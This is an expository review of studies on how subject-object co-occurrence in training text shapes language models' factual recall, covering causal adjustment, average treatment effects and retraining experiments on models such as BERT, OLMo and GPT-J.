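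Smaller models struggle with much simpler problems. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, or word fragments. The test stated three people's birth years and three links between people born in the same year, so the models didn't need to recall anything, only follow one link and read off a year. Guessing would score 33.3%. The largest models of the standard design scored about 50%, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of unrelated text. A correct two-step answer from a model of this size is therefore much more likely to come from a shortcut than one from GPT-6 Astra.

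## Estimating the effect of co-occurrence from existing training data

Experiments that vary a question's wording do not show what in the training text led to the model's answers. Where that text is public, researchers can count how often a subject and an object appear together in it and compare the counts with the answers.

### Rarer pairs, worse recall

Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, studied four open models: three sizes of GPT-Neo (125 million to 2.7 billion parameters) and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. All four were trained on the Pile, a public 800-gigabyte text collection. For each LAMA fact, they counted the documents that mention both the subject and the object. They used these counts to estimate the probability of the object given the subject, roughly the share of documents mentioning the subject that also mention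 the object.

The models recalled a fact less often when this probability was lower. Larger models recalled more facts overall, but the pattern held at every size. It also appeared in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although Kang and Choi had to use counts from the Pile for these models because OpenAI has not published their training text.

Kang and Choi illustrate the danger with made-up counts, in which "Canada" appears with "Toronto" 246 times and with "Ottawa" 19 times. A model that relied on co-occurrence would name Toronto as the capital. They do not report that any model gave this answer, but they do list real errors by GPT-J. It gave London as the birthplace of Tim Mitchell, who was born in Detroit. His name shares 246 documents with "London" and 19 with "Detroit". It also named Google as the owner of Bell Labs instead of Nokia. "Bell Labs" shares 5,167 documents with "Google" and 1,744 with "Nokia".

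In 38% of GPT-J's errors, the wrong answer co-occurred with the subject more often than the right one did. A preference for the answer that co-occurs more often therefore cannot explain the other 62%. Among errors on facts whose right answer was most likely to appear given the subject, the share was zero, and among those whose right answer was least likely to appear, it was 95%. Kang and Choi conclude that co-occurrence bias most impairs recall of rare facts. But some of this rise is arithmetic, because no wrong answer can co-occur more often than a right answer that always appears with the subject, while almost any wrong answer co-occurs more often than a right answer that hardly ever does. A model that picked answers at random would produce a similar rise.

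Kang and Choi then tested whether fine-tuning, a further round of training on a specific task, would weaken the link. They fine-tuned the models on 70% of the facts and tested them on the rest. Accuracy rose substantially and the differences between model sizes almost disappeared, but the models still did worse on rarer pairs, even among the facts they had just been trained on.

In a variant called debiased fine-tuning, Kang and Choi removed up to half of the training set, starting with the facts whose object was most probable given the subject, and trained GPT-J on the rest. For comparison, they trained it on a random subset of the same size. On the full original training set, the debiased version did better on rare facts and worse on frequent ones, as one would expect, since the debiased set kept most of the rare facts and the random set only about half of them. On new facts the two versions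 performed about equally well. Debiasing therefore helped GPT-J memorise particular rare facts without changing how it answered other questions.

Kang and Choi also ran a test without a language model. For each question, they took the list of correct answers to all the questions about that relation and picked the one that shared the most documents with the subject. This was right for about 60% of the facts, about as often as GPT-J when it chose from the same list. So for most LAMA facts, counting shared documents gives the same answer as recalling the fact correctly.

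The correlation between frequency and recall also appears in newer and larger models. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked them with an automated system. Across 16 of these models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, model size and the number of publications on the topic together accounted for 60% of the variation in reference quality. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that a fact's frequency strongly predicted recall in the open model OLMo, and that this relationship emerged early in training.

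None of these correlations shows that co-occurrence causes the answers, because pairs that often appear together probably also appear in more sentences that state the fact. Similarly, a topic with more publications has more references that a model could produce, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their measure combines the number of available references with repetition.

Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026) showed in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* that such correlations can be misleading. They trained small networks on artificial languages generated by rules they controlled. In one version of the experiment, they drew many sets of rules and recorded how often a chosen feature happened to occur in the training data. In the other, they set the number of occurrences themselves. The two versions consistently gave different estimates of how frequency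 affects learning, and in one of three settings the trend reversed. Rules that rarely produced the feature also differed in other ways that affected how easy the feature was to learn.

### A causal graph from facts to predictions

Elazar and colleagues tried to remove this kind of confounding by using a causal graph of how facts in the training data affect a model's answers.

The graph starts with a subject, an object and a relation, which determine whether the triple they form is true. The relation also determines the patterns that can express it, such as "[X] is the capital of [Y]". True facts influence how often a subject and an object co-occur. The facts, patterns and co-occurrence counts influence which sentences people write. Those sentences make up the training text, which shapes the model. The model and the prompt together produce the prediction.

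Elazar and colleagues used the graph to test three hypotheses about what influences a prediction. The exact-match hypothesis is that the model repeats the object from a complete sentence in its training data. The pattern-object hypothesis is that it names the object that appears most often with the pattern, regardless of the subject. The subject-object hypothesis is that it names the object that co-occurs most often with the subject, regardless of the relation. Answering "Chicago" for Obama's birthplace would fit the subject-object hypothesis.

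| Hypothesis | Supposed cause | Comparison | Adjusted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The complete sentence is in the training text | The same fact in a wording that is not in the training text | Pattern, fact and subject-object count |
| Pattern-object | The object is the one most often found with the pattern | The next most frequent object, with the same subject and pattern | Whether the complete sentence is in the training text |
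| Subject-object | The object is the one most often found with the subject | The next most frequent object, with the same subject and pattern | Subject-object count |

The last column follows from the arrows in the graph. A back-door path is a route between a cause and an outcome that starts with an arrow pointing into the cause, such as a route through a confounder. For the subject-object hypothesis, the path runs through the count. A high count makes an object more likely to rank first among the subject's partners. It also means that the model was trained on more sentences about the pair and may have learned the fact from them.

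The back-door criterion states when adjustment solves this problem. The researcher must adjust for a set of variables that blocks every back-door path and contains nothing that the cause itself influences. In Elazar and colleagues' graph, the count is enough to satisfy the criterion for the subject-object hypothesis. The adjustment formula then becomes

P(H | do(T = t)) = Σ_c P(H | T = t, C = c) · P(C = c)

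T is 1 if the object ranks first among the subject's partners and 0 otherwise. C is the number of sentences that contain both the subject and the object, and H is a hit, meaning the model predicts that object. The ATE is the formula's value at T = 1 minus its value at T = 0.

Elazar and colleagues counted sentences in English Wikipedia and a collection of books, the text their models trained on. They sorted the counts into five groups: 0–1, 2–10, 11–100, 101–1,000 and more than 1,000.

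### Matching and anti-patterns

Most objects never appear with a given subject, so almost any model would seem to favour the object that co-occurs most with the subject if that object were compared with all the others. For example, a model won't complete "Barack Obama was born in" with "math". Elazar and colleagues therefore compared only objects of the same type. They also used matching, which pairs each treated case with an untreated one that is as similar as possible. For each subject and pattern, they compared the object that co-occurs most with the subject with the one that co-occurs second most.

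For example, Safari shares 269 sentences with Apple and 256 with Google. If a model completes "Safari is a product of" with "Apple", this counts as a hit for the top-ranked object and a miss for its control, Google. Apple is also the correct answer, so the result does not show whether the model relied on the fact or the ranking.

To separate the two, Elazar and colleagues wrote anti-patterns, which are prompts that take the same type of answer but express a different relation. One anti-pattern for the Safari question is "Safari was sold to". If the relation had no effect on the model's answer, the answer should still be "Apple", but in the paper's example it is "Boeing". For "Paris is not the capital of", the example answer is still "France", the country that appears most often with Paris.

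One researcher wrote 194 anti-patterns for 35 relations, and another checked them. They did not borrow patterns from other relations in the database, because two relations might have the same answer. For example, many people work in the country where they were born.

### The adjustment in numbers

A made-up example shows how much difference the adjustment can make. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 subject-object pairs, and in 400 of them the object is the one that appears most often with the subject. The researcher also knows whether each pair has a medium or a very high count.

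| Count | Top-ranked pairs | Hits | Other pairs | Hits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 100 | 40% | 500 | 20% | 20 points |
| Very high | 300 | 80% | 100 | 70% | 10 points |
| All pairs | 400 | 70% | 600 | 28.3% | 41.7 points |

The model outputs the top-ranked object 70% of the time and other objects 28.3% of the time, a raw gap of 41.7 points. But three quarters of the top-ranked pairs have very high counts, compared with one sixth of the others, and the model outputs high-count objects more often whether or not they rank first. To adjust for this, the researcher weights the gap within each count group by that group's share of all 1,000 pairs. The gap is 20 points for medium counts, which make up 60% of the pairs, and 10 points for very high counts, which make up 40%, so the adjusted gap is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10 = 16 points.

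Matching would give a different figure. If the researcher matched each of the 400 top-ranked pairs to a control with a similar count, using some controls more than once, a quarter of the matched pairs would have medium counts and three quarters would have very high counts. The gap would then be 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 10 = 12.5 points. Neither figure is wrong, because 16 points is the average gap over all the pairs and 12.5 points is the average over pairs like the top-ranked ones. An ATE always depends on which cases the researcher averages over.

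The range of counts in each group also matters. Elazar and colleagues chose each control from the same subject, and its count can be much lower. Paris shares 31,535 sentences with France and 3,042 with Germany. Both counts exceed 1,000, so the adjustment treats them as equal, although one is ten times the other. Part of the effect of a higher count can therefore still look like an effect of ranking first.

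### The estimated effects

Elazar and colleagues tested 32 models that fill in masked words. These included the two standard BERT models, 25 versions of BERT-base trained from different random starting points (the MultiBERTs) and four sizes of ALBERT. RoBERTa's developer had not released the model's training text, so they trained their own version of RoBERTa on BERT's training text. The figures below are ATEs in percentage points.

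| Model | Exact match | Pattern-object | Subject-object |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 2.95 | 12.42 | 18.54 |
| BERT-large | 4.14 | 9.27 | 19.81 |
| MultiBERTs (mean of 25) | 3.73 | 9.12 | 17.83 |
| ALBERT (range of four sizes) | 4.24 to 6.32 | 3.10 to 8.15 | 13.95 to 16.52 |
| RoBERTa-base (retrained) | 5.39 | 16.62 | 5.83 |

Subject-object co-occurrence had the largest estimated effect in every model except RoBERTa, where the pattern mattered more than the subject. Chance differences between training runs are unlikely to explain the result for BERT, because the standard deviation across the 25 MultiBERTs was only 0.58 points. The effect did not shrink consistently as models grew. Elazar and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa may differ because BERT and ALBERT also learned to judge how sentences follow one another, while RoBERTa did not. They trained only one RoBERTa model, so they could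 not test this explanation or measure how much the result would vary between runs.

The exact-match test compares two wordings of the same fact, only one of which appeared in the training text. For example, the text contained "Edmonton is the capital city of Alberta" but not "Alberta, which has the capital city Edmonton". The model answered "Alberta" to both prompts, so this case adds nothing to the effect. A model that learned the fact from one sentence and could apply it to any wording would have an exact-match effect of zero, so the low figures don't necessarily mean that the models learned little from sentences that state facts. The test also counted two sentences as different if one merely had an extra comma.

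#### Differences between relations

The averages combine very different effects for different relations. For the MultiBERTs, the subject-object effect was 0.01 points for occupation, 1.93 for place of birth and 1.96 for field of work, but 50.78 for continent, 57.64 for "capital of" and 57.73 for manufacturer. The Obama example is about place of birth, for which Elazar and colleagues found almost no effect.

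They suggest that the differences may arise because the models retained more facts for some relations than for others, learned to generalise some facts, or relied on cues outside the three hypotheses.

The subject's name is one such cue, since it contains the answer to most of LAMA's questions about manufacturers. Any sentence that mentions the Fiat Multipla also contains the word "Fiat", so Fiat almost certainly ranks first among the terms that co-occur with the car. A model that copies part of the name would then appear to rely on co-occurrence. The causal graph has no variable for the form of a name, so the adjustment cannot separate copying from reliance on co-occurrence. Copying could account for much of the effect for manufacturers, although it is unlikely to explain the similar figure for capitals.

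### Hidden confounders

Adjustment cannot correct for a confounder that nobody measured. Elazar and colleagues call this the "Achilles heel" of most non-experimental research, including their own. A sensitivity analysis, as used in the 1950s debate over whether smoking causes lung cancer, can estimate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain a result away. Elazar and colleagues left this analysis for later work. Retraining a model on altered text avoids the problem, and *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) later reported a test of the subject-object hypothesis by this method.

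The truth of the fact is the most obvious candidate for a hidden confounder. It is in the causal graph, but the formula for the subject-object hypothesis relies on the count to block that path instead of adjusting for truth directly, and the five groups measure the count only roughly. Within a group, the object that ranks first is probably more likely to be correct, as Apple is for Safari.

In the made-up example, suppose the objects in the top-ranked pairs are correct in 40% of cases with medium counts and 80% of those with very high counts, while the other objects are correct in 20% and 70%. A model that always gave the correct answer, regardless of ranking, would produce exactly the hit rates in the table. Its adjusted gap would be 16 points, all of it from recalling facts correctly.

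#### The model that is always right

Elazar and colleagues tested for this by calculating ATEs for two imaginary models. One always names the object its hypothesis predicts, so its ATE is 100 by definition. The other always gives the correct answer from the database. Its ATEs were 1.62 for exact match, 0 for pattern-object and 0.23 for subject-object. These low figures seem to rule out knowledge of the facts as the cause of the effects in the real models.

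However, the subject-object figure is hard to explain. In Kang and Choi's data, the candidate that co-occurred most with the subject was correct about 60% of the time. Their counts came from other text and covered whole documents, so the share may differ here. Suppose that half of the prompts are ordinary questions, and that the top-ranked object is correct in 60% of them and the runner-up in 10%. A model that is always right would have an unadjusted ATE of about 25 points, even if it never scored a hit on an anti-pattern.

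Elazar and colleagues attribute the low scores to their "experimental design" without saying which part is responsible. Their scoring may not have counted a correct answer as a hit for co-occurrence, though the paper's examples are inconsistent on this. "Apple" counts as a hit when the model correctly names the maker of Safari, but "France" does not when it correctly completes "Paris, the capital of". Or the test may have contained few ordinary questions for which the top-ranked object was correct. Until the cause is clear, the score of 0.23 is weak evidence that the estimates for real models exclude factual knowledge.

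Elazar and colleagues also ran untrained versions of the models, with random parameters. The subject-object effects in these versions were all within half a point of zero, so the effects in the trained models must come from something they learned. But this comparison doesn't show whether that was facts or associations, because an untrained model has learned neither.

### What the anti-patterns and answer lists measure

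Anti-patterns are the study's best evidence against the explanation that the models were recalling stored facts, because the correct answer to the original question is normally wrong for the anti-pattern. Anti-patterns that use negation are weaker evidence, though. A model that completes "Paris is not the capital of" with "France" may have recalled a stored fact and ignored the word "not". Elazar and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models handled negation inconsistently. Anti-patterns with an unrelated verb, such as "was sold to", don't have this problem.

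Other anti-patterns, such as "[X] has recently moved to [Y] from Tel Aviv" for locations, have no answer that the model could have learned. For most subjects this move never happened, and the place most closely associated with the subject is as good a guess as any. Elazar and colleagues accept that a good model should make an educated guess when the training text does not contain the fact. They argue that their test is different because its facts come from Wikipedia, but that applies only to the original questions. A model could know where a museum is, use that knowledge when asked, and still guess by association when the question makes no sense.

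The models also had to choose from a list containing only the correct answers for the relation in question, to exclude completions that are true but uninformative, such as "TV" for "True Detective was originally aired on". The anti-patterns used the same list, which could exclude the best answer to the new question and force the model to choose among objects that suited the old one. A weak association may then decide the result, although in normal use the model would have given a different answer. The near-zero results for untrained models show that the list alone does not create an effect, but it could enlarge an existing one, and there are no open-vocabulary versions of the published ATEs to compare them with.

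### How to read an ATE of 18.54

An average treatment effect (ATE) is the difference between two rates, and it equals a share of predictions only under certain conditions. Elazar and colleagues treat it as a share when they write that an ATE of 18.54 means BERT-base will base 18.54% of its predictions on the object that co-occurs most with the subject.

In the made-up example, the adjusted hit rates are 56% for top-ranked objects and 40% for the others. This 16-point difference could arise if ranking first turned 16% of the cases from misses into hits and changed nothing else. It could also arise if ranking first turned 30% of the cases from misses into hits and another 14% from hits into misses. The difference equals the share of cases in which ranking first changed the outcome only if ranking first never turns a hit into a miss. That may well be true, but the data cannot confirm it.

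Even then, the ATE would cover only one kind of influence. It estimates the effect of moving an object into first place by making competing objects less frequent while its own count stays about the same. The adjustment removes any effect of the count itself. A model that favors every object with a high count, whether or not the object ranks first, could rely heavily on co-occurrence and still have a low ATE. So could a model that has both a stored fact and an association for the same answer.

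Hidden confounders, such as the truth of a fact or the form of a name, would probably make the estimate too high as a measure of reliance on co-occurrence, while the adjustment for counts could make it too low. The percentage is also based on a constructed set of prompts, including many that nobody would ask. The estimates are reasonable evidence that association with the subject influenced BERT's answers for some relations, but 18.54% is not the proportion of BERT's factual answers that came from co-occurrence.

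### Confounding in the test itself

In Elazar and colleagues' causal graph, the training text is the cause and the model's prediction is the outcome. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2022), who include much of the team that built WIKI-UNI, instead treat the choice of model as the cause and its test score as the outcome. In *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?*, they examined whether a higher LAMA score means that one model recalls facts better than another, and identified three back-door paths in their graph that can distort the comparison.

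One source of confounding is the wording of the prompt. Habits of language influence both a model's training text and the templates researchers write, so a template may happen to suit one model better than another. On questions about the languages people speak, BERT-large scored between 3.9% and 65.4% depending on which of several equivalent templates Cao and colleagues used. Averaged over all relations, it scored 23.5% with the worst templates and 46.7% with the best. The ranking of the four models they compared changed with the template for 97% of the relations.

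A model's answer can also depend on which name the prompt uses for the subject. BERT-large gave Washington as the capital of "the U.S." but Chicago as the capital of "America". When Cao and colleagues replaced the subject's name with other names for the same thing, all four models kept the same answer for fewer than 40% of the facts on average. Co-occurrence counts also depend on the name, so a researcher who counts only "America" and not "the U.S." may miss much of the relevant text.

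The remaining path runs through the choice of facts. LAMA's facts come from Wikipedia, which BERT trained on and GPT-2 did not. To measure the effect, Cao and colleagues gave both models extra training on 99,000 sentences and varied how many came from the Wikipedia passages behind LAMA. When none of the sentences came from those passages, BERT-large scored 33.1% and GPT-2 medium scored 22.1%. When all of them did, the scores were 42.5% and 33.1%, a gap of about 9 points, compared with more than 16 before the extra training. A large part of BERT's original advantage therefore came from its training data.

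Cao and colleagues' remedy uses the same adjustment formula, with prompts and names in place of co-occurrence counts. If M is the model, E its score, R the relation, p a prompt and x a test item with a particular choice of name, then

P(E | do(M = m), R = r) = Σ_p Σ_x P(p, x) · P(E | m, r, p, x)

Testing each model with several randomly chosen templates and names and averaging the results makes model rankings more consistent. In an experiment that ranked eight models 1,000 times, using a different sample of 20 relations each time, the most common ranking came up in 5.5% of the runs with a single random choice of template and name. The figure was 25.5% with LAMA's original templates and names, and 68.5% with averaging.

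Averaging over more wordings would make the rankings steadier even if the causal graph were wrong, so the improvement doesn't confirm the graph. The method also depends on how the researcher weights the templates, and Cao and colleagues weighted them all equally, although people use some wordings far more than others. Averaging over templates and names also can't make up for differences in training text, because every test item still comes from LAMA and BERT was still trained on Wikipedia.

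The two graphs address different errors. Cao and colleagues' method can make a comparison between models fairer, but it could miss a model that relies entirely on co-occurrence, since such a model could do well under every template and name. Elazar and colleagues' method tests for that reliance. Their prompts cover several wordings of each relation, which reduces the risk that one odd template determines the result, but their graph does not include the choice of name.

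### From BERT to newer models

All the ATEs above come from BERT-era models, the largest of which has a few hundred million parameters. The method requires the full training text, so researchers outside the company that built a current commercial model cannot apply it to that model. The ATEs therefore provide little evidence about how often today's strongest models rely on co-occurrence.

*Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used a related design to test somewhat newer models on a different task: comparing two things, such as the lengths of two rivers. It tested ten open models with up to 32 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 3, OLMo 2, Qwen3 and Mistral. The researchers recorded whether each of four factors favoured the correct answer: the popularity of the two things, their order in the question, their association with words such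 as "longest", and the model's own estimates of the two values. They then selected equal numbers of questions for all 16 combinations of these factors, so that the effect of one factor could not be mistaken for the effect of another.

When association favoured the correct answer, the models were typically 1.05 to 1.15 times as likely to get it right. This was the weakest of the four effects, but it was present at every model size. Popularity raised the chance of a correct answer by a factor of 1.1 to 1.25, and order had a larger effect than either. Having accurate estimates of their own made the largest models about 1.5 times as likely to answer correctly. Lehmann and colleagues inferred association from word vectors, which reflect how words are used together in general, rather than from counts of co-occurrences in the training text. They warn that balancing controls only for the factors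 they measured, and Elazar and colleagues' adjustment has the same limit.

A model's reliance on frequency can also change during training. In the retrained RoBERTa, the pattern-object and subject-object effects levelled off after about 20 passes through the training text, while the exact-match effect rose slowly from about the thirtieth pass. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, found a clearer sequence in models that learned to compare countries, films and people. Early in training, the models tended to choose whichever of the two items had appeared more often in the text so far. Later they favoured the item in one position in the question, and then they began to choose by the true values. The phases came in the same order in OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, although a phase was missing for some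 tasks and model sizes.

When Chan and colleagues trained small models on text that mentioned all countries about equally often, the early preference for frequent names was weaker. In models trained on text with ordinary, uneven frequencies, the preference faded but never disappeared. Late in training, these models were still more accurate when the correct answer was the more frequent of the two countries.

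## Removing or adding training text and retraining the model

Elazar and colleagues had to estimate what a model would have answered if its training text had been different. Researchers can instead test this directly by altering the text, retraining the model and asking both versions the same questions. For example, if they remove the documents that mention both Astrid Lindgren and Sweden, the difference in accuracy between the two versions is the effect of those documents.

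Both versions of the model answer the same questions, so a difference in their answers can't come from how hard a question is, whether the fact is true, or whether a name gives the answer away. Statistical adjustment can miss these confounders.

Removing documents that mention both "Lindgren" and "Sweden", however, changes more than how often the two names appear together. The model trains on less text unless the documents are replaced. Each name also becomes rarer, so the model may handle either one less well, regardless of whether it has learned the link between them. The mix of topics shifts too, because much of the text about Lindgren is about children's books. A convincing experiment needs a comparison that accounts for each of these changes.

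### An early test with deleted documents

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) first counted the training documents that mention both the main entity and the answer for each question in two large question sets. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They used entity linking, software that matches names in a text to entries in a database, so that different names for the same person count together.

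Accuracy rose with the number of matching documents. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of the TriviaQA questions that had about ten matching documents and more than 55% of those that had about 10,000. Kandpal and colleagues argue that this is not because questions about rare facts are harder, since people did best on the questions with the fewest matching documents. But those people had the relevant background text in front of them, so their scores suggest that the questions were clear, not that the facts were easy to remember.

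The retraining experiment is better evidence. Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of English web pages. They sampled 100 TriviaQA questions from each frequency band (1 to 10 matching documents, 10 to 100, and so on), deleted all the documents that matched those questions, and trained a new model from scratch on the rest. The new model did much worse than the original on questions that had many matching documents before the deletion. On questions with few, the two models scored about the same, since the original had also done badly on them.

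The deletions removed about 30% of C4, and the new model trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall. Kandpal and colleagues say they account for this by looking only at questions whose documents they had deleted, but a general decline affects those questions too. They could have measured the decline on questions whose documents were still in the training text. A slight decline is unlikely to explain a large loss on the frequent questions, but it makes the size of the deletions' effect uncertain.

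The experiment also can't show which kind of deleted text affected the model's answers. When Kandpal and colleagues read one matching document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, 27% contained something relevant but not enough, and 40% contained nothing relevant. Deleting all the matching documents therefore removed both statements of the facts and co-occurrences that didn't state them.

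### Rewriting short stretches of OLMo's training

Nadkarni and colleagues, including Elazar, altered much less text and kept its total amount nearly constant. They used two open models, OLMo 2 1B and 7B, which have about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. OLMo 2's developers publish its training text in order, along with checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), so the team could return to a checkpoint, change the documents that came next and rerun only that stretch of training.

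They first had to find out when the models learned each fact. They tested the 1B model at 20 checkpoints over its first 10,000 training steps and the 7B model at 30 checkpoints over its first 30,000. At each checkpoint, the model chose the object of a fact from a list of candidates. A fact counted as learned at the checkpoint where the model first chose correctly, provided it also did so at every later one. By this definition, the 1B model had learned at least 80% of its facts by step 4,000, and the 7B model by step 3,000.

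The facts came from 12 relations in ParaRel, a set of Wikidata facts with sentence templates. For each stretch of training, the target facts were the ones that the model had learned by the end of the stretch and whose subject and object appeared together in some of that stretch's documents.

To suppress learning, Nadkarni and colleagues replaced these documents with unrelated ones from the next stretch. More than 96% of the replacements had the same number of tokens as the originals. In a more drastic version, they replaced every document that mentioned either the subject or the object.

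| Model and training steps | Target facts | Documents replaced: both entities | Documents replaced: either entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, steps 1,500–2,000 | 121 | 2.9% | 24.0% |
| 1B, steps 2,500–3,000 | 367 | 4.7% | 35.0% |
| 7B, steps 2,000–2,150 | 272 | 2.2% | 43.7% |
| 7B, steps 3,000–3,150 | 62 | 0.5% | 17.3% |

To promote learning, they moved documents matching facts that the model would normally learn in the next stretch of training into the current one, replacing unrelated documents. This changed between 1.3% and 9.9% of the documents. Everything else stayed the same, including the order of the other documents and the learning rate. They ran each version five times because reruns on identical text gave different results, which they attribute to how training is spread across several processors.

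Removing co-occurrences lowered accuracy on the target facts in all four stretches, but accuracy stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above the majority baseline, which always gives the most common object for the relation. Removing every mention of either entity completely prevented the model from learning the facts. Adding co-occurrences raised accuracy above its original level but not to 100%, even though the model would have learned all these facts by the end of the next stretch. Accuracy on the other facts in the test hardly changed in any of these experiments, so a general decline or improvement can't explain the results.

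#### Why accuracy stayed above the baseline

Co-occurrence in the replaced documents was therefore one cause of learning, but not the only one. Nadkarni and colleagues suggest several others, including co-occurrences in earlier stretches of the training text, chains of facts that link the two entities across documents, and co-occurrences of similar terms.

The earlier stretches of training are the most obvious possible explanation. Before each experiment, the model had trained for at least 1,500 steps on unaltered text that may have mentioned the same pairs. When the model was wrong at the start of a stretch, it may still have ranked the right answer a close second. General improvement during the stretch could then have moved that answer into first place without any new text about the pair.

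The subject's name sometimes contains the answer, as with the Fiat Multipla. In such cases, Nadkarni and colleagues counted a co-occurrence only if the object also appeared separately, but a model asked about the Ferrari 365 could still copy "Ferrari" from the question. This may explain some of the remaining accuracy on relations about products and origins of names, but not on relations such as citizenship.

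#### What removing every mention changes

The complete suppression of learning is harder to interpret because the intervention that produced it replaced 28% to 53% of all tokens in that stretch of training, compared with 1% to 8.5% for the version that targeted co-occurrences. It also removed the answers themselves. For example, suppressing the fact that the Lemon Bucket Orkestra comes from Canada meant removing every document that mentions Canada. A model that has trained for hundreds of steps without the word "Canada" may be less likely to give it as an answer to any question.

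The stable accuracy on other facts is some evidence against this explanation, because some of those facts probably share answers with the target facts. But the comparison group also includes facts the model had never learned, and accuracy on those could not fall much. A better test would use only comparison facts that the model already knew and that share an answer with a target fact.

In a further experiment, Nadkarni and colleagues replaced the co-occurrence documents with documents that express the same relation between other entities. Accuracy dropped about as much as with random replacements. The drop therefore came from losing text about the particular pair, rather than from having fewer examples of a relation such as citizenship.

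#### Questions without a clear pair of entities

Nadkarni and colleagues also tested multiple-choice questions, many of which don't name two entities. They used BM25, a keyword search, to rank documents by how well their words matched each question and its correct answer, then replaced the top 1,000 for each question. On MMLU, a test covering 57 school and university subjects, this reduced the 7B model's accuracy on the target questions from 84.8% to 46.8%, still well above the majority baseline of 26.9%.

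The starting figure of 84.8% is below 100% because training involves chance. The researchers chose questions that the model answered correctly at that checkpoint, but when they reran the stretch on the original text, it got about 15% of them wrong. This loss ranged from 10% to 22% across the three question sets and two model sizes. Some facts that count as learned at a given checkpoint are therefore borderline, and another run would not have learned them by then. The repeated runs on unaltered text keep this noise from being mistaken for an effect of the altered documents.

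These experiments cover only short, early stretches of training. By the end of training, many of the same pairs have appeared far more often, so removing 150 or 500 steps' worth of co-occurrences might make no difference to the final model. Rare facts, which models tend to learn later, may depend more on individual documents than these early facts do.

### Documents that match but do not state the fact

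Both experiments identified relevant documents by the names in them. To check how many of these documents contained the answer, Nadkarni and colleagues gave GPT-5 each target question from the 1B experiments, its correct answer, and up to 20 of the documents. GPT-5 judged that 9.8% to 61.3% of the documents contained enough information to answer correctly, depending on the question set and the search method. Its agreement with a human annotator was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.54, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

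Even in the best case, nearly two fifths of the matched documents did not contain the answer. Some may still have helped the model guess. For example, a document that places a musician in a Copenhagen orchestra makes Denmark a reasonable guess for his citizenship.

Matching by name also misses documents that state the fact without using the expected name. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) show in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* that a model can still reproduce a passage after exact copies of it are deleted from the training text. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and found 50-token passages whose second half a model could reproduce word for word when given the first. They then deleted these passages and retrained the model from scratch. When they deleted only exact copies, the new model could still complete about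 40% of the passages. When they also deleted partial matches, it could complete about 1%.

Liu and colleagues traced the surviving completions to near-duplicates, shorter overlapping fragments and passages that anyone could continue, such as a counting sequence. Their experiment tested exact wording, not facts. A fact can appear in many more forms than a passage can, so a filter based on names probably misses more. If a model still gives the answer after the co-occurrences are removed, it may have learned the answer from a statement that the filter missed, so it is not necessarily guessing.

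### Three routes to an answer in Persian

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, retrained models on a much larger scale relative to their size, and included a control for the amount of text. They started with a model trained almost entirely on English text and gave it further training on 60.5 billion tokens of Persian. The models have 572 million parameters. The study asks whether a model can use facts in Persian that it learned in English, and its causal graph has three routes to a correct answer:

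- The model learned the fact from English text and transferred it to Persian.
- It learned the fact directly from Persian text.
- It worked out the answer from a shallow cue, such as a name that suggests a region.

Oji and colleagues tried to block the second route by altering the Persian text and the third by changing the wrong options in the test. To do this, they built SIFT, a set of 500 facts with 25 for each of 20 relations. Of these facts, 386 have subjects known around the world, and 114 have subjects with roots in Iran or the wider Persian-speaking world. A native speaker checked the facts and wrote five Persian templates for each relation.

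They prepared the Persian text in several ways. For co-occurrence removal, they deleted every sentence that contained both the subject and the object of a fact, including spelling variants and alternative names. For subject removal, they deleted every sentence that mentioned the subject. In another version, they replaced those sentences with ones that name the subject but give no information about the fact. For the control, they deleted a similar amount of text at random but kept every sentence that mentioned a subject or object from SIFT.

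Each question offers the correct object and four wrong ones, so guessing would score 20%. The table gives accuracy in Persian when the wrong options are chosen to resemble the correct answer (close) and when they are drawn from the objects of other facts with the same relation (random).

| Persian training text | Reduction in text | Close options | Random options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | – | 46.6% | 61.6% |
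| Co-occurrence removal | 0.61% | 40.0% | 54.2% |
| Subject removal | 8.50% | 32.4% | 42.4% |
| Subject in neutral sentences only | 8.09% | 28.0% | 35.2% |
| Random removal | 7.79% | 47.2% | 61.4% |
| None (English model) | – | 26.0% | 31.4% |

Random removal had almost no effect, so having less text doesn't explain the 14-point drop after subject removal. Kandpal and colleagues lacked this comparison. It doesn't control for topic, though, because subject removal takes out sentences about well-known people, places and companies, while random removal leaves them in place. Oji and colleagues limited this problem by leaving very common subjects out of SIFT. Iran, China, Russia, Samsung and Microsoft alone would have accounted for about 6% of the text.

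Removing co-occurrences lowered the score by 6.6 points, about a third of the original model's lead over the English model, although it deleted less than 1% of the text. The rest of the lead could come from English, from cues or from facts still present in the Persian text. For example, if one sentence names Einstein and the next says that "he" died in Princeton, the filter keeps the second sentence.

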